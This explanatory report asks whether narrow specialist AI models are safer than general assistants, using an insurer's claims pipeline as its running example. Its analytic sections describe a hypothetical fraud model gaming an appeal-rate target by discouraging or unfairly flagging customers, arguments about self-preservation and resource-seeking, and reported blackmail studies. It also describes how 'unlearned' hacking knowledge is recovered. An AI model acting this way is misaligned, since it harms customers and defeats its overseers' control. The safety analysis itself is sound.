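# Narrow specialist AI models or one general assistant: which is safer to deploy

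## The two ways to deploy AI, and what companies do now

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, write software or summarize a contract. Companies now use them for everyday work and have to decide how to divide it up. A company can rely on one general assistant, a single broadly trained model that does many different jobs with little change between them, or split the work among narrower systems that each have one role.

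Companies mostly choose between narrow and general systems based on quality and cost. The choice also matters for safety, because a narrow system seems to leave less room for harm. A model that only reads invoices would presumably be unable to help anyone make a weapon, or to pursue its own plan across the company's computers. Whether a narrow system is safer depends on what the company has made narrow, and companies narrow their systems in quite different ways.

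### From training to product

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic first trains a model on text. The model guesses the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure compares the guess with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers. The model also learns most of its refusals of harmful requests during this later training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

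A company can use the resulting model as it is, or treat it as a base model, the starting point for something narrower. Companies usually narrow it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. An insurer might collect 20,000 old claims and its staff's decisions on them, then adjust the model's weights until it makes the same decisions as the staff.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. An adapter is cheaper because the company trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the base model's weights fixed. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used form, a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, about 16.8 million numbers, might gain two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Their product has the same shape as the original grid, so the software can add the two together. The company trains only the 65,536 numbers in the thin grids, less than half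 a percent of the number in the original layer. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system for improving small models already in use, relies on LoRA alone for its text-generating models. Four "different" specialists may therefore be one base model with four small adapters, and share almost all their knowledge.

Much of what makes a product distinctive is added without changing the model's weights. System instructions are text the company places before every conversation to tell the model its job and which rules apply. Tools are functions the model can call, such as looking up a policy or sending a payment. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. An agent is a model that works through a task this way, choosing its next tool call as it goes.

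Companies rely heavily on instructions. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on the software-monitoring firm's customer data, estimates that system instructions made up 69% of the text those customers' models took in during March 2026. The rest included what users typed and what tools returned.

### One assistant or four roles

When an insurer receives a letter about a burst pipe and a ruined kitchen floor, it has to read the letter, check that the policy covers the damage, judge whether the claim looks fraudulent, and pay. It can give all of this work to one general assistant with access to the mailbox, the policy database, the fraud records and the payment system. Or it can set up a pipeline, in which four roles each do one step and pass the result on.

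The insurer could fill the four roles in its pipeline with four specialist models, meaning models whose weights have been trained for one domain or task. That training can be fine-tuning, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) or pruning (removing weights). The insurer could also run one general model four times, with different instructions and tools each time. This would be role restriction, which limits a model to one job without changing its weights. A company can use specialist models, role restriction or a pipeline without the other two. For instance, a single fine-tuned model could handle the whole claim without a pipeline.

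The usual terms tend to blur this distinction. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broad tools for an open-ended set of tasks, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. Its example of a domain-specific agent is an airline reservation agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. In the paper's experiments, this kind of agent ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are among the most general models, so "domain-specific" describes the agent's tasks and tools rather than the underlying model.

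Insurers have built versions of both arrangements. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars over food that spoiled in a power cut. Nemo has seven agents. A planner starts the work, a cyber agent monitors data security, and others check the coverage, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then writes up the decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The automated steps take under five minutes. Allianz does not name the models behind the agents in that account, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are seven specialists or one general model with seven sets of instructions, a difference that matters for safety.

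Lemonade, an American insurer, was already using one program to handle every step of a claim in December 2016. Claims Journal (2017) reported the company's account of a theft claim for a $979 parka that month. By that account, Lemonade's claims bot, AI Jim, reviewed the claim, compared it with the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approved it and sent payment instructions to the bank, all within three seconds. AI Jim could initiate payments, but it was a narrow program rather than a general assistant, because it predates today's broadly trained models.

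### What a system can do, reach and aim at

AI Jim shows why the different meanings of "narrow" need to be separated. A system's capability scope is the range of tasks it can do, whether or not anyone asks it to. If the insurer tells a general model to score fraud and nothing else, the model can still write computer viruses, and the instruction only makes it less likely to do so.

Permission scope is the set of data and tools a system can access and the actions it can take. A payment tool that rejects sums over $500 narrows that scope. An instruction never to pay out more than $500 does not, because the model could still request a larger payment and the software would make it.

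Goal scope is how much of the world a system acts to change, over how long and to what degree. A fraud checker that only tries to score each claim accurately has a small goal scope. If it acted to reduce the insurer's fraud losses for the year by whatever means it could find, its goal scope would be large, even though it would still be called a fraud checker.

These scopes can vary independently. AI Jim had a small capability scope but a permission scope that extended to a bank account. BRIAN, a generative AI system that Allianz has in Britain, leans toward the opposite combination. It answers underwriters' questions using only the guidance documents that the company has uploaded. Whatever else the underlying model could do, its job in BRIAN is to find a passage, summarize it and link to it. Goal scope is the hardest to determine, because an engineer can list a system's tools and at least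 test its abilities, but no configuration file records what its behavior is aimed at.

### What companies build

The most detailed evidence on current practice comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had put agents in front of real users, and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main results concern the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot.

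General models dominate. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed frontier models, the most capable models on the market, whose weights the developers don't release. Engineers tried the strongest models they could get and kept whichever worked best. They rarely rejected a model over price, because the agent was saving the time of nurses or senior engineers, and the cost of running it was negligible compared with their pay. The other three teams chose open models for reasons such as very high volumes or rules against sending sensitive data to an outside supplier.

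Fourteen of the 20 teams did no weight tuning. Two teams said that ready-made models already met their needs. Others cited the labor involved and the need to repeat fine-tuning, at the company's own expense, when the supplier releases a new version. Instructions carry over more easily. Five teams did fine-tune, three of them only for certain corporate clients, and four of the five used the tuned models alongside off-the-shelf ones. Another team, in biomedical research, used models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Tuning was more common where speed mattered. Of four teams with strict limits on response time, three had adjusted a model's weights. A few companies train their own models, but nothing in these interviews suggests that this is usual.

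Of the surveyed systems, 59% combined several models, but this is weak evidence for specialization. Only 22 respondents answered that question, and in interviews teams gave reasons that had little to do with dividing work among experts. Some sent easy subtasks to a cheaper model. Voice products needed a speech model as well as a language model. At least one team kept an old model running because the newer one broke its workflow. Some scientific teams did pair a chemistry model with a general reasoning model, which is closer to what people usually mean by specialization, but they were the exception.

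Where these systems are narrow, it is because of limits that teams set outside the model. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of steps in advance. One team's agent, which automates insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It completes each subtask by itself but can't change the order or the objective. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five (60 people answered). Six teams also gave their agents read-only access to data, and three kept them in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of the real environment. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could sometimes bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

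The teams did this for reliability. They wanted the agent to do the same correct thing every time but lacked good automatic tests for that, so they kept the steps few and had people check the output. Pan and colleagues report that teams put correctness ahead of security and expected the restrictions to provide security as well. Hardly any teams seem to have chosen a narrow design because they worried about what goals an AI system might have.

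Pan and colleagues present their results as qualitative evidence of how teams work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They found teams through their own professional networks and at events for people who build agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and six of the 20 systems were still pilots. The study's design excluded projects that failed before reaching users.

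### Newer surveys

Later surveys also found that most respondents did not fine-tune their models. LangChain, an agent-software company, gathered 1,340 responses in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Of the respondents, 57% did not fine-tune and more than three-quarters used several models. Notion, which makes workplace software, and two partner firms surveyed 1,053 people who build with AI in May and June 2026. Eighty percent adapted their models by rewriting instructions, 26% by fine-tuning and 22% by reinforcement learning. Amplify Partners, an investment firm that helped run the survey, reports that 41% were fine-tuning in the 2025 edition. The wording of the question may have changed, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning would also reduce the share.

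Permissions, by contrast, are getting broader. Among the teams in the Notion survey that use agents, 90% now let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier. Most of those still require a person in the loop, but 25% of the teams using agents grant full autonomy. The respondents are enthusiasts, with founders and chief technology officers the largest group, and more cautious industries may lag well behind. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) graded software work at 12 companies by level of AI involvement. None had reached level 4 or 5 in production. The four companies at level 2 gave agents bounded tasks, such as reviewing code or analyzing logs, and put the output through human review, tests or other checks before using it.

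The number of models a company uses is a poor guide to how it divides its work, because a company can use several models and still give each job to one of them from start to finish. Datadog found that more than 70% of its customers use three or more models, and Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) found that 78% of companies on its platform use at least two model families. But when Datadog followed individual requests through agent applications, 59% involved a single service call and only 18% involved three or more. Datadog describes these agents as "largely monolithic".

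These surveys all look at systems that companies build, so they largely miss the general assistants that companies buy for their staff, which are also spreading. *AXA rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to employees worldwide* (Recamara, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the French insurer was giving its whole workforce a single general assistant. At Allianz, the company behind the seven-agent pipeline, employees have an internal chatbot called AllianzGPT and can request Copilot or Claude, according to Allianz's *AI at Work*. Allianz also pays some claims with no person involved. It processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, and uncertain cases went to human experts. Handing a hard case to a person or a larger model is called escalation.

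## Whether a narrow role gives an AI narrow goals

Much of the appeal of narrow AI comes from the assumption that a system's role determines its goals. A system that only scores claims, for example, presumably has no goal beyond the score. The best-developed defense of this assumption predates today's chatbots and depends on conditions that many current systems don't meet.

### Drexler's case for services

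In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that people could get the abilities of a superintelligent system from a large collection of services, each of which performs one kind of task, such as translating text or steering a car. He called this model comprehensive AI services. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could keep growing without any one system in it having to be general. Drexler was arguing against a view that was common among AI safety researchers. They expected AI development to lead to a single system, far more capable than any person, that plans and acts to achieve its own goal.

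A service in Drexler's sense delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. One of his examples is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received. A more intelligent version would translate better, but it would have no more reason than the existing one to try to influence which sentences it receives later.

Drexler was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same few subgoals, including staying in existence, gaining resources and becoming more intelligent. An agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to get rich both do better if nobody can switch them off. Drexler accepted this but pointed out that it applies only if the agent's final goals concern the future. A translator that finishes in two seconds gains nothing by acquiring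 more computers and would lose time trying.

He also argued that a service would lack the skills for other tasks. Abilities that a task doesn't need use computing power, so developers who want a cheap and efficient system will remove them, much as engineers who optimize a car for racing end up with one that can't carry passengers. This works only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and if the developers count both the resources a system uses and its side effects against it.

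### The argument in three premises

For a company choosing between one assistant and several specialists, the safety argument comes down to this:

1. Narrow training makes a system competent only at its task.
2. A system that is competent only at its task cannot pursue wider ends.
3. A set of such systems has no wider end either.

If all three premises are true, the insurer can set up its four-role pipeline without worrying that some part of it is working toward a goal nobody chose. The pipeline could still make mistakes or treat customers unfairly, since the argument covers only the system's goals.

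Drexler thought an AI system could have narrow aims and still have broad knowledge. Good translation, for example, takes some understanding of sport, chemistry and human motives. He expected translation systems to acquire that understanding and still do nothing but translate. He left open how many other tasks work the same way.

### What a specialist model inherits

The premise about competence is weaker now than it was in early 2019, when it was reasonable to expect developers to train a separate model for each job, using as little computing power as the job allowed. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. Developers have since found it far cheaper to train one base model and fine-tune it for each job.

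This reverses Drexler's point about cost. When the insurer fine-tunes a base model on 20,000 old claims, the model can already write software and persuasive emails, because its developer has paid for the training that produced those abilities. The 20,000 examples don't penalize the model for having them. Removing them would cost extra, and if the insurer trains only an adapter, the weights that hold them don't change. Cost does favor a smaller model later, because large models are expensive to run and a company may have millions of claims to process. But the company would be switching to reduce the model's size, and it may never check which abilities are lost.

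Drexler has since acknowledged that he envisioned specialized systems, whereas large language models are a single general technology that can provide many services. He thinks his model still holds because companies can adapt a general system to a focused role. But in a reply to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 reassessment of his report, one reader argued that AI was heading toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Companies do give general models narrow jobs, as did most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. A hundred copies of a model doing unconnected jobs are not yet a unified entity, though they share any faults in the base model.

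In a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (since retitled *The Resource Frame*), Drexler (2025) no longer relies on limited ability. He recommends that systems which take actions have scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability", and he holds that a smarter system is better in every role. He now bases his case for expecting narrow aims on how developers produce models. He explains that training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on training tasks, and that the system's own survival is not part of that objective, whereas animals evolved every ability they have because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

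The same essay describes an important complication for specialists built from language models. These models learn from text by and about people, who value their own survival and pursue power and long-term plans. The models can reproduce these patterns when something in the context brings them out. Drexler calls this "contingent agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that depends on how developers trained and deployed a system, and he considers it easier to correct than a built-in drive.

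A fraud checker made from a language model starts with patterns from many stories about investigators, including some who broke the rules to catch a cheat. Fine-tuning on claims might weaken those patterns or leave them unchanged. Fine-tuning on the wrong examples can make a model's behavior worse in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

### How a narrow goal can be unlimited

Even if the insurer obtained a model that knew only about claims, the model's goal could still be too broad. A goal's scope includes its domain (the part of the world it concerns), its time horizon, and its quantity (how much of the result is enough). Limiting what a model knows mainly limits the domain.

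The insurer might train its fraud model to maximize the share of claims that close without an appeal. This is a plausible objective, because customers tend to appeal when they think the company has made a mistake. The domain is narrow, but the objective sets no point at which the share is high enough.

Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 claims a month and 60 customers appeal, so 94% of claims close without an appeal. Better scoring prevents 25 of those appeals, the ones from honest customers whom the old model wrongly flagged, and raises the share to 96.5%. The other 35 come from customers who were flagged correctly and appeal anyway. More accurate scores won't prevent those appeals, but the model could raise the share further in other ways. It could let doubtful claims through, since customers who are paid don't appeal. If it also writes the explanations, it could make an appeal look hopeless.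 Or it could flag more customers who seldom appeal, perhaps because their English is poor, and fewer who have lawyers.

All of this requires only knowledge of claims and the people who make them, so a specialist could learn all these tricks and might well be better at them than a general assistant.

The model wouldn't need to form a plan, either, because training would favor whatever outputs led to fewer appeals. Drexler gives the real example of social media, where algorithms that companies optimized for engagement produced addiction and polarization while doing what the companies had selected them to do. His 2019 report mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included keeping conversations going for as long as possible. Conversation is a fairly harmless domain, but that objective sets no limit on how long a conversation should last.

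A system built for a narrow domain can act far outside it if its goal is to maximize something without limit. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in conversation around 1990 that a system whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could turn every resource it could get into chess-playing machinery. Drexler's own example is a system with full internet access that is trained to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then spread false news about the company, or crash a power grid.

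The premise that limited competence prevents wider ends is partly right, since the claims specialist couldn't crash a power grid. Missing abilities restrict what the specialist can do in pursuit of an unlimited goal, but they don't limit the goal itself. Within its own domain, it has all the abilities it needs to pursue that goal too far.

### How far ahead the results count

The fraud model's time horizon depends partly on how the insurer scores it. If the insurer scores each claim decision separately, nothing that happens after a decision affects its score. If the insurer scores the model on its record for the year, it also rewards behavior that changes which claims arrive later in the year. For example, discouraging customers from filing difficult claims would improve the model's record.

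Some researchers think long tasks almost necessarily give an AI wider aims. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI has to pursue some target robustly to do well on long tasks, because it will keep meeting obstacles. That target may not be the one its developers intended. Soares compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a messy set of other goals that had gone along with reproduction in the past.

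Drexler draws a different conclusion from how training works. Training a system to win a game, he writes, doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. The disagreement is about whether training on long tasks makes a system persistent in other situations too, or only gives it a skill that it uses when asked. Both sides argue from analogy and from how training works, and neither offers an experiment that would settle the question. But Drexler also ties self-preservation and resource gathering to goals about the indefinite future, so both accounts suggest that an insurer should be more careful with a year-long assignment than with a single claim. The short runs that Pan and colleagues found in most production systems may have kept this problem small so far.

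### A bounded version of the fraud role

A better assignment for the fraud model would be "score this claim, then stop". The domain is one claim, and the horizon ends when the model returns a number. The quantity still needs a limit, because Minsky's remark also applies to a score. If the insurer asks for the most accurate score, the model can always search another record or contact another neighbor. It would be safer to tell the model to use only the documents in the file, take no more than 30 seconds and return a number from 0 to 100. Managers could still check the appeal rate every month, as long as nobody trains the model to raise it.

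These limits make some fraud harder to catch. A model that processes one claim at a time won't detect that 15 claimants used the same repair shop and the same photographs. Catching a fraud ring means comparing claims over months, so the insurer will be tempted to widen the model's role again. The insurer could instead add another bounded check, such as one that searches the month's claims for repeated photographs and then stops.

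Careful wording also can't guarantee the behavior. If Soares is right that training can produce targets its designers didn't intend, a model trained on a bounded task might still learn a different target that also scored well during training. The insurer would have to test for this.

However, the bounded assignment doesn't require a specialist model. The insurer could give a general assistant the same instruction, file and 30 seconds. A specialist trained to maximize claims closed without appeal would have a wider goal than that assistant, despite knowing far less. Whether an AI has narrow goals seems to depend more on how a company sets the task and what it rewards than on whether the model is a specialist.

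### Whether narrow systems add up to a wide one

The remaining premise is about collections of systems, which Drexler argued have no tendency to turn into one big agent. There is no standard way to combine the aims of separate agents into one, and developers can set services against each other, with one proposing an answer and another looking for its flaws. Some services are fixed functions that can't adapt to each other's purposes. In the insurer's pipeline, helping the role that checks for fraud would not advance the aim of the role that checks coverage.

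Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that something has to coordinate the services. As AI advice improves, a person coordinating them will slow the work down without improving it, so companies will be under pressure to give that job to AI too. An AI overseer that can combine services for any task would need a broad understanding of the world. Unlike a service that translates sentences, it would also have to carry out and monitor complicated plans over long periods. If its owners told it to "maximise shareholder value", it could use all the bounded services to pursue a goal that has no limit. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

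Ngo also doubted that companies could split up the most valuable work. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that job. He described a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He still thought that a superintelligent system made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent would, but he doubted that such a system would stay divided under competition.

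Ngo's objection is about a coordinator that can take on any task, but coordinators in current pipelines often have a much narrower job. The planner agent in Allianz's Project Nemo, for example, coordinates only the handling of small claims for spoiled food. The premise about collections holds only if the coordinator is as limited as the services it coordinates, and even then a pipeline might act in ways that none of its parts does alone. Drexler himself wrote that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behavior "must be a real concern".

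### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

A newer way of thinking about narrow AI largely avoids the question of goals. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AI that surpasses people in all areas, distinguishes autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at tasks). It says that power and risk are greatest when all three are high, and that only humans have this combination at present.

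*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and its contributors kept this framework when they revised the agenda in 2026. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent within its field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little intelligence or generality. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have high autonomy and intelligence, yet the agenda rates the risk of people losing control of it as negligible because it would lack generality. The agenda recommends research on how to limit each property. To reduce generality, developers could make a model unlearn dangerous subjects or distill a smaller model that covers only one domain.

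The three properties are more useful to an insurer than a model's goals because they are easier to examine. However, the examples are expert judgments, and the agenda doesn't measure how risk changes as a system gains or loses one of the properties. The judgment about the car concerns loss of control over the AI and doesn't cover the risk of an ordinary collision.

The framework is also hard to apply to specialists made from general models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a global catastrophe, treats autonomy as a property of a whole deployment rather than of the model inside it. The insurer can therefore lower the fraud checker's autonomy by taking away its tools. Generality is harder to remove, because restricting the checker's role can make it look as narrow as AlphaFold on a chart of the company's systems without changing its weights. The paper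 also warns that even a system of limited ability can have large consequences if people deploy it widely or give it a critical role. A fraud score that several big insurers relied on could be such a system.

None of the framework's three properties covers the scope of a system's goals. A system low in generality might have modest goals, or it might have an unlimited goal and few means of pursuing it. The framework does not distinguish between these cases, which is reasonable as long as the means stay limited.

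### AlphaFold, Waymo and the missing abilities

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, has argued for specialized systems in the New York Times. In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he cites studies in which generative AI deceived its operators or tried blackmail when something threatened its existence. He argues that AlphaFold and Waymo's driving systems won't misbehave that way "because their operating parameters are much ...".

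AlphaFold surely won't blackmail an engineer, but that gives little support to the idea that narrow roles produce narrow goals. AlphaFold takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and returns a three-dimensional structure. Blackmail requires knowing that the engineer exists and has a secret, understanding that people fear exposure, and being able to send a message, and AlphaFold can do none of these. Even if it somehow had a goal of staying in operation, it would behave exactly the same, because it could do nothing to pursue that goal.

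AlphaFold differs from a chatbot in two other ways that might matter. It didn't learn from human conversation, so it had no opportunity to pick up the patterns of self-preservation that Drexler worries about. And in an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus described it as neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. If AlphaFold is dependable because of that design, a purely neural specialist would not share the advantage, however narrow its role.

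Waymo's cars are a better test because they act in the physical world and meet situations that nobody planned for. They have a real permission scope and a real time horizon, though it is only as long as a trip. But a driving system can't write a threatening email, so its record on the road is little evidence of what it would do if it could. Its task is also naturally bounded, since the trip ends when the passenger gets out. Both of Marcus's cases combine a narrow task with missing abilities, so we can't tell from them which of the two prevents the misbehavior.

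A company that can buy something like AlphaFold may not care about the explanation, since a system without the relevant abilities is safe from this kind of misbehavior whatever its goals are. The explanation matters when the job involves language. The insurer's system has to understand a customer's letter about a burst pipe, and today the practical way to do that is to use a broadly trained model. A specialist built this way keeps at least some of the abilities that AlphaFold lacks, so the insurer would be relying on it to have narrow goals. Marcus's examples provide no evidence about whether it would.

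### An experiment that would separate goals from abilities

Researchers could test this by giving different models the same job and the same chance to act outside it. The models might score 5,000 insurance claims in a simulated company. One would be a general assistant instructed only to score claims, another would be the same assistant fine-tuned on old claims, and a third would be a small model trained only on claims data. The researchers would choose versions that scored claims about equally well, so that differences in skill didn't explain the results.

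Each model would learn that the company judges the fraud team by the share of claims closed without an appeal. The tool for looking up claims would also, apparently by mistake, accept a command that cancels a customer's appeal. Nobody would tell the models to use the command or forbid them to. The researchers would count how often each model used it.

That count wouldn't be enough by itself, since a model might leave the command alone only because it couldn't work out how to use it. So the researchers would separately ask each model to cancel an appeal for a legitimate reason, such as a customer having filed it twice. Suppose both models could cancel a duplicate appeal nearly every time, but the general assistant misused the command in 8% of runs and the fine-tuned specialist in 1%. That would be evidence that the specialist had narrower goals, because it could use the command but misused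 it less often. If the specialist failed at the duplicate appeals, its good behavior would look more like AlphaFold's and might only reflect a lack of ability.

The whole test could also be repeated with the bounded assignment, in which the models are not told about the appeal rate. If the misuse disappeared for all of them, the wording of the task would matter more than the choice of model. If misbehavior is rare, any such study would need many runs, since telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate by the usual statistical standards takes about 2,300 runs for each model. Advanced models can also often tell when they are being tested. A general assistant might behave well because it recognized the test, while a specialist that had lost that ability behaved as it usually does and looked worse.

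No published study appears to have tested whether a specialist model has narrower goals than a general assistant in the same role. Research on emergent misalignment compares the same model before and after narrow fine-tuning, but it mostly trains on deliberately bad examples and doesn't give both versions the same job and the same opportunity to misbehave. The blackmail studies that Marcus has in mind tested general models without a specialist for comparison. The claim that specialists have narrower goals therefore remains a hypothesis, with plausible arguments on both sides.

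Companies can learn something about their own systems without waiting for the full experiment. An insurer can ask its fraud-specialist model to write a short program, plan a trip or draft a persuasive letter. If the model does these things well, a lack of ability isn't what keeps it in its role.

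## How a model is made narrow, and how much generality remains

The way a developer makes a fraud-detection model mostly determines whether it can also write a program or plan a trip. Fine-tuning adds a skill to a general model and leaves most of its other abilities in place. At the other extreme, a developer can train a model on fraud detection alone, so that it never learns anything else. The methods in between remove varying amounts of a model's general ability, some much less than their names suggest.

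### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning a base model on old claims doesn't penalize its other abilities, so most of them stay. Some may fade by accident as the weights change, and the model's refusals are especially likely to weaken. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. A little more fine-tuning on a relevant task can then revive an ability that seemed lost.

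Researchers have since found signs of this inside the models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from its inputs and passes it on. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. They studied models deliberately trained to misbehave, so a claims model might differ in detail.

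If the insurer trained only an adapter, the insurer can restore the original general model by switching the adapter off. Anyone who obtains the files can do the same.

### Training a model to forget

Developers can also use fine-tuning to remove knowledge, which is called unlearning. The simplest method adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text on a dangerous subject less accurately, while training it normally on other text so that it stays useful. An insurer could try this to remove hacking skills from a claims model.

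The usual check on unlearning is a multiple-choice test, and models often seem to pass it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone cybersecurity unlearning and concluded that most of the methods hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the suppressed answers.

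The same report describes a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger whose result is harder to dismiss. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its original level. The models can't have learned those facts from the fine-tuning, so they must have retained them.

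An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which researchers reworded questions and used strategic prompts to recover supposedly forgotten facts. They succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). A poor score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a specialist model lacks an ability.

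### Distillation

In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the output of a large teacher. Given part of a claims letter, the teacher might assign a 70% chance to "covered" as the next word, 25% to "excluded" and 5% to everything else. Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities match. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information per example than the correct word alone would.

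The student has its own weights, so what it can do outside its role depends on where those weights started and what text it was trained on. If the weights start as random numbers and the text is all about claims, the student has little opportunity to pick up the teacher's knowledge of hacking. In a proof of concept cited by O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues used distillation on filtered text to suppress abilities robustly, though only in models with up to 500 million weights. But Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, cite earlier work in which students did substantially better if they had general training before distillation. Developers therefore have good reason to start from a general model, but the student can then keep abilities unrelated to its role.

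### Pruning

Pruning starts with a trained general model and a sample of text from the narrow domain. The developer deletes the parts of the model that seem to matter least for that text, then usually retrains what is left. If each skill had its own neurons, pruning would be an ideal way to make a specialist, because the developer could keep the neurons for the narrow domain and delete the rest.

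Michaud and colleagues tested how close real networks come to this. They gave each removable part g, such as one neuron with all its connections, a score:

s(g) = | average of [ L(full network) − L(network without g) ] |

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. The average is over examples from the narrow task. If the loss is 1.30 with a neuron and 1.34 without it, the neuron's score is 0.04. The developer deletes the lowest-scoring parts first. Testing every neuron in a language model separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated its neurons' scores from the loss's gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight.

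They first used an artificial puzzle called compositional multitask sparse parity. Each input is a row of zeros and ones, in which the first few digits are switches that select a question and the rest are data. In a small version with two switches and six data digits, switch A could select the question of whether the first three data digits contain an odd number of ones, and switch B could select the same question about the last three. If the data are 101 100, the answer to A is no, because there are two ones, and the answer to B is yes, because there is one. With both switches on, the question is whether all six digits contain an odd number of ones. They contain three, so the answer is yes. A network that can already answer A and B has an easy way to answer the combined question, because the total is odd exactly when one of the two answers is yes and the other is no.

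For the pruning test, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of questions, each with three simple questions and one that combined them. They then pruned each network as much as they could while keeping its skill at the first combined question. A little retraining often brought back part of the skill at the second combined question, which pruning should have removed. The result varied a lot between networks that differed only in size and random starting weights, and in some the unwanted skill really was gone.

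An extra training step before pruning worked much better. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted question and added a group-lasso penalty to the loss:

R = sum over all parts g of √(sum of the squared weights in g)

Training then minimizes L + λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with the weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to R, and one with the weights 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5, but the penalty pulls both toward zero with the same force. The weights of a neuron that doesn't help with the wanted question therefore shrink to almost zero, while a useful neuron keeps its weights because shrinking them would raise L. After this step, the researchers could prune more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

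They then tried to narrow a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta. They deleted at least half of its neurons, along with other components, and retrained it on Python code. For comparison, they trained some models on Python from scratch and distilled others from a larger Llama model. With the same size and amount of new training data, the pruned models predicted Python substantially better than either alternative. This is a practical advantage for anyone who already has a general model, but the comparison doesn't count the data originally used to train Llama.

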